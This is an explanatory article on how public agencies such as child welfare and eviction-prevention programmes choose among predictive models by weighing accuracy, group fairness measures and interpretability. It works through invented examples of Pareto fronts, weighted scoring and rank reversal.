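# Choosing among prediction models in the public sector: why accuracy, fairness and interpretability are hard to weight, and when stakeholders should decide

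## What is an agency choosing between when it picks a prediction model?

Public agencies use prediction models to decide whom to help, which buildings to inspect and which cases to investigate. A prediction model is a statistical procedure that uses records about a person or property to score how likely an event is, such as a stay in a homeless shelter or a serious safety violation. Staff then rank the cases by score and start with the highest. Developers can build thousands of models from the same records, and these models produce different lists. One list may include more people who go on to need help, while another serves racial groups more evenly or comes from a model simple enough for a caseworker to check by hand. When no model is best on every measure, the agency cannot choose from test results alone.

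Child welfare agencies in the United States increasingly face this decision. Most still assess risks to children with manual tools that rely on preset questions and weights, according to *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026), a brief in which the federal Administration for Children and Families (ACF) argues for predictive models instead. By August 2026, ACF had awarded $6 million for pilots in eight states, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation (OFA Peer TA, *ACF Awards $6 Million to 10 Jurisdictions*, 2026). Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, already uses a predictive model in *Hello Baby*, a programme open to every family with a newborn, to place each participating family in one of three tiers of support. Because maltreatment is rare, simple eligibility rules bring in many families at low risk, according to *Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize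 Families for Prevention Services* (Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues, 2025).

### From case records to a ranked list

Suppose an agency can offer support to 100 families and holds records on several thousand that might need it. It could serve the first 100 to apply, or it could rank all the families by predicted need and approach the top 100.

Allegheny County has considered a very similar change for tenants facing eviction, about 100 of whom it can help each month. Vajiac, Frey and colleagues (2024) worked with the county on this and describe the work in *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance*. Under the existing process, tenants call a helpline and join a waiting list. In a typical monthly cohort, about 75 people became homeless within a year, and about 50 of them had never asked for help. The researchers took everyone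 with a recent eviction case who was not already homeless and computed about 7,000 features for each person. A feature is a single fact, such as the number of days since the last eviction. They also recorded a label, which is the outcome to predict. In this case, it was whether the person used homelessness services in the following 12 months. Training a model means running a procedure to find patterns that link features to labels in past cases. The trained model then scores people whose outcome nobody knows yet.

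Choosing what the models should predict, known as the label, is a policy choice that comes before any comparison of candidate models. *Bridging the gap* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of American tax audits, where predicting how much income a taxpayer misreports, rather than only how likely misreporting is, spreads audits much more equitably between rich and poor.

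Developers can look for the patterns in many ways. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results. A decision tree sorts people by a sequence of yes-or-no questions, and a random forest averages the answers of many trees. Each method also has settings, such as the number of trees and their depth. Nobody knows beforehand which combination of method and settings will do best on a given problem, so developers train a large grid of them. Vajiac and colleagues trained more than 5,000 variants. A wide grid can also give an agency a real choice between models. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021) describes a grid meant to produce models that vary as much as possible in both bias and accuracy.

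Developers then test every variant on cases later than those it was trained on, which is called temporal validation. To test a model for January 2019, the Allegheny team trained it on data up to that month, drew up its list of 100 people, and counted how many became homeless by January 2020. They repeated this for other dates. *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (2020) warns that the more usual test, which splits the records without regard to time, can put information from the future into the training data. Such leakage is easy to miss. In Allegheny, a marker showing that a resident's age was an estimate turned out to be a strong predictor of homelessness, because a later visit to a social service could overwrite the age field and so reveal what had happened after the prediction date. As a last check, the team drew up a list in September 2022 without influencing the county's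 decisions. Over the next year, 22 of the 100 people on it used homelessness services, close to the 20 that the historical tests had suggested.

### Accuracy, fairness, interpretability

"Accuracy" here means getting predictions right. It is usually measured by precision at top k, the share of the k people selected who turn out to have the predicted need or outcome. The agency's capacity sets k. The overall percentage of correct predictions is a poor substitute when the event is rare. *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support* (Veale, Van Kleek and Binns, 2018) reports a police modeller's account of a road collision model that looked "100%" accurate to senior managers because hardly any of its 40 million records involved a crash, although its precision was 20%. In Allegheny, the best random forest and the best logistic regression each averaged 20 correct choices in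 100. Ranking tenants by how recently they had last been homeless, which needs no trained model, gave 15. An approximation of the first-come-first-served queue gave 3, and picking at random gave 2.

A related measure is recall, the share of all people with the need whom the model selects. For one cohort and a fixed k, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, note that precision determines recall, because both count the same correctly chosen people. Ranking models by one therefore ranks them by the other. Recall becomes informative in its own right once developers compute it separately for each group. The recall ratio is

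recall in the disadvantaged group ÷ recall in the comparison group,

and a value of 1 means parity. If a list reaches 8% of the families in need in the disadvantaged group and 10% of those in the comparison group, the ratio is 0.80.

The argument for this measure is that a programme with few places will miss most people in need whatever it does, but it can give people in need the same chance of a place whichever group they belong to. The measure also works for small programmes. Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, built a model with the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office to choose 150 people for whom staff would prepare social service plans, in a population where more than 18,000 would have a new case or jail booking within six months. Recall was 0.66% for white people and at most 0.81% for any group. The ratio between these figures shows the difference, which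 is lost if they are reported as the share of people missed, because both then round to 99%.

Recall suits programmes that help people. Where a high score leads to an investigation or a penalty, people wrongly flagged have the stronger complaint, and measures based on wrong flags can conflict with measures based on recall. An agency may also want higher recall for one group than for another. The two best Allegheny models had average recall ratios of 1.34 and 1.14 for Black relative to white residents. Black residents made up 14% of the county's population but 60% of those who became homeless, and the researchers wanted a ratio above 1 to reduce that disparity, so they counted these results as a success. Choosing that goal is a value judgement about what matters and how much, which data alone cannot settle.

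Interpretability, how far a person can understand how a model reaches its scores, has no agreed measure, but agencies still care about it. Staff at two tax agencies told Veale and colleagues that they explained the logic of their models to the departments that used them, and for this reason often passed over more complex methods that they had the skill to build. A contractor building a risk score for knife crime among gang members first agreed a target accuracy of around 75% with the police, then cut the model from 18,000 variables to 8 so that people could see how it worked. That target acted as a floor, a minimum level on one criterion that every acceptable model must reach.

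### Five invented models

In an invented example, the agency with 100 places has tested a grid of models and is considering five. Four are opaque ensembles, which combine too many decision trees for anyone to follow by reading them. The other, Model D, is a scorecard of ten items, each worth a few points, which a caseworker can add up on paper.

| Model | Form | Correctly chosen families out of 100 | Recall ratio |
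|---|---|---|---|
| A | opaque ensemble | 62 | 0.60 |
| B | opaque ensemble | 58 | 0.80 |
| C | opaque ensemble | 55 | 1.00 |
| D | ten-item scorecard | 57 | 0.75 |
| E | opaque ensemble | 56 | 0.70 |

With model A, 62 of the 100 places go to families that need support, more than with any other model. But a family in need from the disadvantaged group is only 60% as likely to get a place as a family in need from the comparison group. For now, we consider only these two criteria and assume that the agency wants more correct choices and a ratio between the two groups' chances that is closer to 1.

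The agency can rule out model E immediately because B has more correct choices (58 against 56) and a better recall ratio (0.80 against 0.70). Nobody who accepts these two criteria has a reason to prefer E, however much or little they care about fairness. E is a dominated model, meaning that another candidate matches or beats it on every criterion and beats it on at least one. B also dominates D, with one more correct choice and a ratio 0.05 higher. No candidate dominates A, B or C, because switching from one of them to another improves one criterion and worsens the other. Such models are called Pareto-optimal, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, and the set of results they achieve is the Pareto front. On a chart of correct choices against the recall ratio, these three points form the outer edge of the grid's results.

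If interpretability also counts, B no longer dominates D, because a caseworker can read D but not B. The Pareto-optimal models are then A, B, C and D. E is still excluded because it is as opaque as B and worse on every other criterion. D returns, though no measurement has changed, because someone decided that interpretability matters. The choice of criteria therefore affects which models are options before anyone compares them.

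The agency still has to decide how much of one criterion to give up for a gain in another. Moving from A to B raises the recall ratio by 0.20, but the agency correctly chooses four fewer families, so four more places go to families that did not need them. Moving from B to C raises the ratio by another 0.20, with three fewer families correctly chosen. Choosing D over B means one fewer family and a ratio 0.05 lower, but the agency gets a model its staff can explain. Because the figures in this invented example are exact, the only disagreement left is about values. A real agency could not take a one-family gap at face value. The random forest in Allegheny averaged 20 correct choices in 100, but ranged from 14 to 25 depending on the test period.

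An agency could settle that disagreement by giving each criterion a weight, a number for how much it counts relative to the others in a combined score, and picking the model with the highest total. The proposal below uses a different method.

### The proposal of Chor, Rodolfa and Ghani

The proposal comes from *A Conceptual Framework for Using Machine Learning to Support Child Welfare Decisions* (Chor, Rodolfa and Ghani, 2022), a guide for child welfare agencies. The framework has seven steps. An agency first identifies the decision it wants to improve, then checks whether it has suitable data. Third, it formulates the prediction problem (who is in the cohort, what the label is, how long the list should be). Fourth, it develops the models, which includes settling the evaluation criteria and the grid. Fifth, it compares, selects and understands the models. It then runs a field trial and deploys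 the chosen model. Finally, it maintains and monitors the model, since performance may degrade as policies and populations change.

Their worked example is a monthly list of the 100 foster children at highest risk of having to move to another home within six months, whom caseworkers could refer to a programme that tries to keep placements stable. They measure accuracy by precision in the top 100 and fairness by differences in recall between racial and ethnic groups. They also want some interpretability, so that caseworkers can tell when to override a score and which service might fit a child. Chor, Luo and colleagues later built such models for *Exploring Machine Learning to Support Decision-Making for Placement Stabilization and Preservation* (2025), using the records of 12,621 young people in a Midwestern state. Their random forests reached ten times the baseline precision among the 100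 with the highest predicted need.

The choice between models comes in the fifth step. By then the developers have thousands of results, one for each model on each test period. They must first combine these over time, either with a plain average or with more weight on recent periods if policy has changed. The authors accept numerical weights for this purpose, but they write that weighing accuracy, fairness and interpretability against one another quantitatively is "generally difficult to implement". They find it more tractable to ask how fair the most accurate model is, how accurate the fairest model is, and what shape the Pareto front has. They would ask similar questions about interpretability, though they concede that the answers will be less quantitative.

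Of the five invented models, A is the most accurate, but its recall ratio is 0.60. C is the fairest and finds 55 families, seven fewer than A. B closes half of A's gap to parity and finds four fewer families than A. A scorecard that people can read has results close to B's. These comparisons don't require anyone to decide how many points of recall ratio a family is worth.

The developers then take these options to the stakeholders, who include officials, front-line staff, the people the model scores, and the public. Under this proposal, stakeholders should help judge which sacrifices are acceptable, such as a small loss of accuracy for better fairness, and should justify the resulting choice by the agency's needs and goals. The role of families is less clear. Chor and colleagues want the people most directly affected to help decide what fairness means, but in their worked example, the open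 forums for comparing candidate models bring together developers, caseworkers and administrators.

Two of the three authors, Rodolfa and Ghani, had taken much the same position before. They were part of the Los Angeles project team, which laid out several options and described the question of how to weigh equity, efficiency and cost as "fundamentally one of policy and judgment", to be worked out in long conversations with the City Attorney's Office. They and their coauthors in Vajiac et al. also recommend showing policymakers a "palette of model options" along with their trade-offs.

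The 2022 paper asserts in a single sentence that weights are difficult, without giving a reason or citation. Its worked example adds that agreement on weights in advance would be hard to reach "in this case", and that interpretability has no quantitative metric. An agency might face either of these obstacles without the other. For example, a director who decides alone doesn't need anyone's agreement, and an agency comparing only precision and recall ratios has numbers for both.

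The worked example shows, perhaps by accident, how easily a statement of importance can change. At one point the imagined agency treats efficiency and racial fairness as equally important and has "some preference" for interpretable models, provided they perform about as well as the rest or slightly worse. A few pages later it "equally values" all three criteria. Under the first description, the agency with the five invented models could choose the scorecard D over B if it considers the loss of one family and 0.05 on the recall ratio slight. Under the second, it can't tell whether to choose D until somebody decides how much interpretability is equal to one family.

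## Why do accuracy, fairness and interpretability resist a common scale?

Accuracy, fairness and interpretability each need their own measure before anyone can weigh them against one another, and choosing a measure already involves value judgements. If an agency changes how many families it lists, or its view of which errors hurt people, a different model can count as the most accurate or the fairest, even though no model has been retrained.

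### Accuracy depends on the number of places and the cost of errors

Precision at top k depends on the number of places as well as the model. Chor and colleagues point out that the best model for picking the 100 children at highest risk may not be the best for picking 500. Suppose the invented agency gets money for 500 places. Model A found more families in need than B among the first 100 (62 against 58), but A may be good at spotting extreme cases and poor at separating moderate ones. If A finds 210 among its first 500 and B finds 230, B is more accurate for 500 places, so the models' ranking depends on the budget. Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024) found in *Resource-constrained Fairness* that the number of places also affects how much an agency gives up for fairness.

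When an agency has a fixed number of places for families, it can compare models without deciding which kind of error is worse, because each additional correct choice means one fewer wasted place and one fewer missed family. At a child abuse hotline, staff can open more or fewer investigations, so one kind of error can fall while the other rises. For example, two models might screen the same 1,000 calls, 200 of them about a child in danger. The first flags 150 calls and finds 110 of the children, with 40 false alarms. The second flags 390 and finds 150, with 240 false alarms. The second model finds 40 more children but sends investigators to 200 more families without cause. It is better only if missing a child is more than five times as bad as a needless investigation.

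Nobody can calculate that ratio from the call records. For tools that predict reoffending, *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates that a missed case is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm. The first hotline model is better at the bottom of that range, and the second is better at the top. Comparing the models by their overall percentage of correct predictions still assumes a ratio, because it counts a missed child and a needless investigation as equally bad.

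### Why fairness measures conflict

Researchers have proposed more than 20 measures of fairness (Robertson, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024, *A Human-in-the-Loop Fairness-Aware Model Selection Framework for Complex Fairness Objective Landscapes*), and an agency can't satisfy them all. The best-known dispute over this concerns COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova showed that both findings could be true of the same score. When groups reoffend at different rates, as they did in this data (51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants), making the rating equally reliable for both helps to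 produce the gap that ProPublica found.

The derivation needs four quantities, each computed within one group:

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group that has the need or outcome.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is precision among the people the model flags in that group.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the group's recall.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people without the need whom the model flags.

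In a group of N people, N × p have the need, and the model correctly flags N × p × TPR of them. For each person it flags correctly, it flags (1 − PPV)/PPV wrongly. With a PPV of 0.8, for example, that is one wrong flag for every four correct ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of people wrongly flagged, and dividing by the N × (1 − p) people without the need gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

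If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates, only the first factor differs, so their false positive rates must also differ. The table gives an example with two groups of 1,000 people, both with a PPV of 0.8 and a TPR of 0.6.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate p | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| People with the need | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Wrongly flagged | 75 | 30 |
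| People without the need | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 0.15 | 0.0375 |

People who are not in need are four times as likely to be wrongly flagged in group 1 as in the other group, although flags are equally reliable in both groups and the model finds the same share of people in need. To lower group 1's false positive rate to the other group's 0.0375 at the same precision, the agency would have to cut recall in group 1 from 0.6 to 0.15, finding 75 people in need instead of 300. It could instead keep the recall and raise precision in group 1 to 0.94, but it may not be able to predict need that accurately.

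The conflict disappears if base rates are equal or predictions are perfect, but agencies can rarely count on either. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites proofs that, when base rates differ, no two of these measures can hold together: equal selection rates, equal error rates and calibration (the same score means the same probability in every group).

These results concern exact equality, which an agency may not need. *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) reports that if groups may differ by a small margin, many models satisfy three fairness measures at once, and that there can be more such models when places are few. Part of the reason may be that few places keep false positive rates low, so the gap between groups is small. With a recall of 0.006, about the level in the Los Angeles programme, the model in the table would have false positive rates of 0.0015 and about 0.0004. These differ by only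 about a tenth of a percentage point, though one is still four times the other. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) finds another exception when people change their behaviour in response to the rule. That could apply to tax compliance, but it seems less relevant to families at risk of homelessness.

### Matching the measure to the programme

An agency can't have every kind of equality, so it has to decide whose complaint matters most. Rodolfa and colleagues drew up a chart for this decision in the Los Angeles project, and Chor and colleagues recommend it to child welfare agencies as the "fairness tree". The first branch separates punitive programmes from assistive ones. If a court detains people with high scores, a false alarm means jailing someone who would not have offended. In Los Angeles, staff used a support plan only if the person came back with a new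 case. A false alarm wasted staff time but hurt nobody, whereas a person the model missed came back and found no plan. Agencies therefore tend to compare false alarms across groups in punitive programmes and missed cases in assistive ones.

The later branches depend on how many people the programme can serve and which people the agency wants to compare.

| Programme | People compared | Measure |
|---|---|---|
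| Punitive | everyone in the group | false positive share: wrongly flagged ÷ everyone |
| Punitive | people the agency acts against | false discovery rate: wrongly flagged ÷ all flagged |
| Punitive | people who gave no cause for action | false positive rate |
| Assistive, many places | everyone in the group | false negative share: missed ÷ everyone |
| Assistive, many places | people left out | false omission rate: missed ÷ all not flagged |
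| Assistive, many places | people in need | false negative rate: missed ÷ all in need |
| Assistive, few places | people in need | recall |

Programs with few places need a separate row because some measures no longer help to choose between models. In Los Angeles, 4.4% of more than 415,000 people had a new case or booking within six months. Whichever 150 people the model picked, about 4.4% of the rest would have one, so no choice of model could equalize the false omission rate between groups.

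The choice of fairness measure can change whether a model counts as fair. Suppose the model decides who is penalized in the two groups of 1,000 above. The false discovery rate is 0.20 in both groups, so the model is perfectly fair by that measure. But group 1 fares 2.5 times as badly as group 2 by the false positive share (0.075 against 0.03), and four times as badly by the false positive rate.

In child welfare, even the first branch can be hard to settle. An investigation may protect a child but also threaten the parents with losing that child, and Chor and colleagues describe such decisions as punitive or assistive in their effects on families. Charts of this kind can also mislead. *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) gives a lending example using a different chart. A lender that wants to widen access to credit would follow the chart to equal approval rates, which can do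 more harm than good. Another path through the same chart leads to equal false positive rates, which would prevent that harm.

After choosing a measure, the agency still has to decide how fair a given value is. Recall of 8% in one group and 10% in another is a gap of 2 percentage points, while recall of 40% and 50% is a gap of 10, but the ratio is 0.8 in both cases. *Aequitas* (2018), a toolkit for auditing models, lets users set a tolerance, such as treating any ratio of at least 0.8 as fair. The invented models B and C both pass under that rule, and C's better ratio makes no difference.

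Fairness can also mean something other than equality between groups. In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) also build scores from other theories of justice, including John Rawls's principle of judging an arrangement by how well the worst-off group does. Suppose one model has a recall of 10% in both groups, and another has 12% in the disadvantaged group and 18% in the comparison group. The first is fairer if fairness means equality, but the second is fairer on Rawls's principle because the disadvantaged group does better under it. The second model also finds more people in need, so on that principle there is no trade-off between fairness and performance.

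Some of these disagreements are openly political. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (Rahman, Pan and Foulds, 2025) contrasts measures that accept differences in risk between groups as the result of effort, talent or choice with measures that treat them as injustices to correct. Anyone who puts a single fairness number into a weighted score therefore takes a side in this disagreement.

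### Interpretability depends on the reader

The easiest measure of interpretability is the size of the model. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020), which deals with rules for allocating housing support, counts the branching points in a decision tree and the features it uses, and treats higher counts as less interpretable. Anyone can check these counts, but the two can rank trees differently. One tree may use 3 features and 40 branching points, and another 8 features and 10 branching points. The counts also don't measure how much easier a smaller model is to understand. The contractor who cut a knife crime score from 18,000 variables to 8 surely made it easier to follow, but it would be meaningless to call it 2,250 times easier.

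An agency could instead rank models' interpretability by type, placing a scorecard above a random forest, but this gives at best a rough order, because a large enough decision tree is harder to read than a small regression. Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025), in *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, point out that transparency can refer to the whole model, its separate parts or the algorithm behind it. A caseworker can work through the ten-item scorecard, model D, from start to finish. A statistician can read the parts of a logistic regression on 7,000 features one at a time, but nobody could work through the whole model by hand.

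Interpretability can also be measured by testing people. Hunsicker and colleagues treat understandability as something users perceive, which researchers can measure with a survey, though people may think they understand a model when they don't. A stricter test would show caseworkers some records and count how often they correctly predict the model's score, or how often they notice that a wrong entry has distorted it. The resulting percentage is closer to a true quantity than a count of features is.

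The percentage of a model's scores that people can predict depends on who those people are as well as on the model. Chor and colleagues expect administrators to want summary figures, such as the share of cases above a given score, and caseworkers to want a checklist of the important predictors. A parent who wants to contest a score needs to know which record raised it and whether that record is correct. Staff might predict a model's scores nine times out of ten while a parent who can't see the records has no way to challenge one, so an agency that wants a single interpretability number has to decide whose understanding counts.

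### Is there a common unit of value?

Suppose the agency settles all of this. It has 100 places, measures fairness by the recall ratio, and measures interpretability by how many scores its caseworkers can predict. Every model now has three numbers in different units. To combine them, the agency needs to know how much of one it would give up for a given gain in another.

Philosophers call two values incommensurable when no common unit measures them. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, defines this as the lack of a cardinal scale, which measures how far apart things are, as a yardstick does. An ordinal scale only ranks them. A weight in a combined score requires a cardinal scale because it sets how many units of one criterion make up for losing one unit of another.

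One argument against a common unit starts from how people value things. Chang explains that if the same unit measured the worth of a child and of a beach holiday, our attitudes to losing them should differ only in degree, which many philosophers find absurd. *The Specification Trap* (2025) applies this point to machine learning. It cites Isaiah Berlin's view that basic values often conflict, and concludes that for weighted sums "there is no right weighting to know". Berlin's view may support this conclusion less than the paper suggests, because on Chang's reading he meant that some values cannot be fully realised together, and that alone does not rule out a common measure.

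A more exact argument uses small improvements. Andersson and Hsieh (2025), in *Incommensurable Values*, give Joseph Raz's example of a choice between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. The same argument applies to prediction models. Suppose officials compare A (62 families, a recall ratio of 0.60) with C (55 families, 1.00) and judge that neither is better. If the two were equal, any improvement to C would make it the better model. But if developers improved C to find 56 families at the same ratio, officials might still not judge it better than A. In that case, A and C were not equal, even though neither was better. No single scale can represent this, because any two numbers on a scale are either equal or one is higher.

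Critics reply that the officials may not know which model is better. Others say that "better" is vague, as "bald" is, so borderline cases have no definite answer. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl go further in *The case for comparability*, arguing from how comparative words work that of any two things with a value, one must be at least as good as the other. Carlson and Risberg (2024) dispute some of their arguments in *In defense of value incomparability*. Even if Dorr and colleagues are right, the agency would learn only that a ranking of A and C exists, not what it is or how many families a step in the recall ratio is worth.

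### No common unit does not mean no rational comparison

People often compare unlike goods without a common unit. *Hard Choices*, also by Chang, observes that a lifetime achievement adds more to someone's life than a slice of apple pie. Nobody could say how many slices the achievement is worth. Some choices between models are just as easy. Nearly everyone would accept one fewer correctly chosen family to raise the recall ratio from 0.60 to 1.00, and few would accept 50 fewer to raise it by 0.01.

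Boot (2017), in *Problems of Incommensurability*, accepts such cases but argues that they leave the important ones unsolved. In Boot's main example, a health service can treat 500 of 1,000 patients. Half of the patients have a serious form of a disease and would each gain one year of healthy life from treatment. The other half have a milder form and would each gain two. The service can treat the patients in greater need, or it can produce twice the benefit by treating the others. Boot holds that if neither need nor benefit is definitely more important, and both differences are large enough to matter, then neither policy is better and the two are not even roughly equal. Reasoning then cannot settle how to weight need and benefit, and the case for either policy stays incomplete. The economist Amartya Sen has said that unlike values cause no trouble once our priorities or weights are clear enough,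 but Boot answers that the problem is finding the right weights.

Boot's argument is strong against anyone who claims to have discovered the correct weight, but weaker against an agency that admits to choosing one. Aristotle denied that money could measure every value but, as Chang notes, he also suggested that an agreed currency might serve well enough for practical purposes. Kinney (2025), in *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms*, argues formally that anyone who cares about both accuracy and fairness has good reason to value a model by a weighted sum of the two. That supports using a weighted sum, but the agency would still need to choose the weights.

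Choosing a model can be rational even if no weight is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two standards for a justified choice. The stricter one requires the chosen option to be at least as good as every alternative, which nobody can show for A or C if they can't be ranked. The looser one, associated with Sen, requires only that no alternative is better. Chang takes a position between these, on which two options can be "on a par", meaning they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equal, and a person may rationally commit to either.

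The looser standard can leave an agency with a worse model if it chooses repeatedly. Suppose it starts with model B (58 families, 0.80). A new director switches to A (62, 0.60) because it finds more families. The next director considers A too unequal and replaces it with E (56, 0.70). Each change can be defended, since neither model in either pair is better on both criteria. But E finds fewer families than B and treats the groups less equally. The philosopher John Broome's answer to this kind of problem is that people may reverse an earlier choice if they openly reject it. For the agency, that means recording why it chose B and comparing every later candidate with B as well as with the current model.

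## What does a weight do, and when does a weighted score mislead?

An agency can decide to set weights even if no weight is the correct one. What it then commits itself to depends on how it scales the criteria as well as on the weights. Weighted scores are common. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), they are the dominant approach to fairness in deep learning, where developers train a network on a weighted combination of several objectives. An agency comparing finished models would use the same arithmetic:

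score = w₁ × v₁ + w₂ × v₂ + …

Each v is a model's value on one criterion, each w is that criterion's weight, and the weights usually add up to 1.

Suppose the agency leaves interpretability aside and gives accuracy a weight of 0.55 and the recall ratio a weight of 0.45. If it enters accuracy as the number of correctly chosen families, model A scores 0.55 × 62 + 0.45 × 0.60 = 34.4, and model C scores 30.7. The recall ratio hardly affects the result, because it adds less than half a point to either score while accuracy adds more than 30. If the agency changes only the unit and enters accuracy as a share of the 100 places (0.62 rather than 62 for model A), C wins by 0.75 to 0.61.

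Analysts usually avoid this by rescaling every criterion to run from 0 for the worst candidate to 1 for the best:

rescaled value = (value − worst value) ÷ (best value − worst value)

Among A, B and C, accuracy runs from 55 to 62 families and the recall ratio from 0.60 to 1.00.

| Model | Rescaled accuracy | Rescaled recall ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
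| C | 0 | 1 | 0.45 |

A now wins. The weight of 0.55 is the value of the whole step from 55 to 62 families, so each family is worth 0.55 ÷ 7, or about 0.079. The whole step in the recall ratio is worth 0.45, so each 0.01 is worth about 0.011. A difference of one family therefore changes the score as much as a difference of 0.07 in the recall ratio.

Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, compares criteria to currencies and weights to the exchange rates between them. On this account, it is meaningless to ask whether saving money is more important than saving lives, but sensible to ask how much to pay for a safety feature that saves a given number of lives. Likewise, to justify a weight of 0.55 on accuracy, the agency would have to believe that finding seven more families matters slightly more than raising the recall ratio from 0.60 to 1.00. A general belief that accuracy matters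 slightly more than fairness does not justify that weight.

### How a losing model can change the winner

Suppose the developers add model F, which finds 50 families with a recall ratio of 0.90. C dominates F, but F extends the accuracy scale down to 50.

| Model | Families | Recall ratio | Score without F | Score with F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| B | 58 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
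| C | 55 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| F | 50 | 0.90 | – | 0.34 |

C now beats A by 0.68 to 0.55, although neither the models nor the agency's weights have changed. The exchange rate has changed because the weight of 0.55 is now spread across 12 families instead of seven, so one family is worth only 0.04 on the recall ratio. A has seven more families than C but a ratio 0.40 lower, so A wins only if a family is worth more than 0.40 ÷ 7, or about 0.057.

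Decision analysts call this rank reversal. It violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that the order of two options should not depend on a third. *On rank reversal in decision analysis* (2009) shows that adding or deleting an option can cause rank reversal in weighted sums and in several other methods. The result can also flip when a losing model gets worse. If the agency had kept the dominated model E among the candidates and a retest cut E from 56 correct choices to 50, C would overtake A in the same way. *Algorithmic Detection of Rank Reversals, Transitivity Violations, and Decomposition Inconsistencies* (Borda, Cabral and colleagues, 2025) presents a software test that worsens the losing options one at a time and checks whether the winner stays the same.

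A new option can sometimes be a good reason to reconsider. Officials might learn from F that accuracy can fall much further than they had assumed, and then care less about the gap between 62 and 55. But in this example, the formula has almost halved the value of a family without anyone reconsidering.

The agency could correct the weights whenever the range changes. To keep the old exchange rate, it would multiply the accuracy weight by 12 ÷ 7 and then rescale both weights to add up to 1, which gives 0.68 for accuracy and 0.32 for the recall ratio. A then beats C again, by 0.68 to 0.61. In practice, people seldom correct their weights enough. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) gives the example of a buyer who assigns price a weight of 0.7 and compares three cars costing $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. Rescaling stretches the $200 difference across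 the full range from 0 to 10, so the cheapest car wins easily, even though the most expensive one has better mileage, performance and style.

Another remedy is to remove dominated models before rescaling, a step in Borda and colleagues' software. This removes F, but a Pareto-optimal model can also distort the scale. Suppose the agency gives accuracy a weight of 0.45, so that C beats A by 0.55 to 0.45. The developers then add model G, which finds 63 families but has a recall ratio of 0.10. G is Pareto-optimal because no other model finds as many families. It comes last with 0.45, but it stretches the recall ratio scale enough that A now beats C by 0.70 to 0.55.

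### Why no weights select model B

B came second or third in every comparison so far, and other weights wouldn't put it first. B beats A only if a gain of 0.20 on the recall ratio is worth more than four families, and it beats C only if the same gain is worth less than three. No constant exchange rate meets both conditions. A wins if the gain is worth less than 3.5 families, and C wins if it is worth more.

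A chart shows why. It plots correctly chosen families on the horizontal axis and the recall ratio on the vertical axis, so better models lie further up and to the right. Combinations with the same weighted score lie on a downward-sloping straight line, and the weights set its slope. Moving this line outwards raises the score, so the winner is the last model it touches. At B's recall ratio of 0.80, the straight line from A to C passes through 58.5 families. B has 58, so it lies just inside that line, and at least one of A and C scores higher than B whatever the weights.

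If every weight is positive, the model with the highest weighted sum is always Pareto-optimal, but whether every Pareto-optimal model can be selected by some set of weights depends on the shape of the front (*Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization*, 2026). Where higher values are better, a concave front, meaning one that bulges outwards throughout, guarantees that some weights select each of its points. (Texts that minimise their objectives call the same shape convex.) Where the front dents inwards, no weights select the models in the dent, which *ParetoChat* (2026) calls "unsupported". *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024), a textbook, warns that weighted sums tend to pick extreme solutions and are risky when nobody knows the shape of the front in advance.

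A weighted sum may miss the model people want. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) constructs a case with three Pareto-optimal policies, of which a weighted sum can find only two. The policy it misses can yield the highest value.

*Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) relies on a proof that the front has no dents when developers can choose from every possible classifier, so each point on it is optimal under some set of weights. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) gives another guarantee for training problems in which each group's loss is suitably curved. But an agency chooses from a finite list of tested models, which can have dents even if the theoretical front has none.

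An agency could in principle come close to B's results by tossing a coin each month to choose between A and C. It would find 58.5 families on average, half a family more than B. The recall ratio would be a little lower than B's, at about 0.77 if both groups have equally many people in need, because ratios do not average as counts do. But few agencies would want to tell families that they chose the model by coin toss.

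### Are the weights at fault, or is B?

Given the exchange rates, a weighted sum may correctly reject B. An agency that gives up four families to move from A to B should be willing to give up three more to move from B to C for the same gain, unless its values change along the way.

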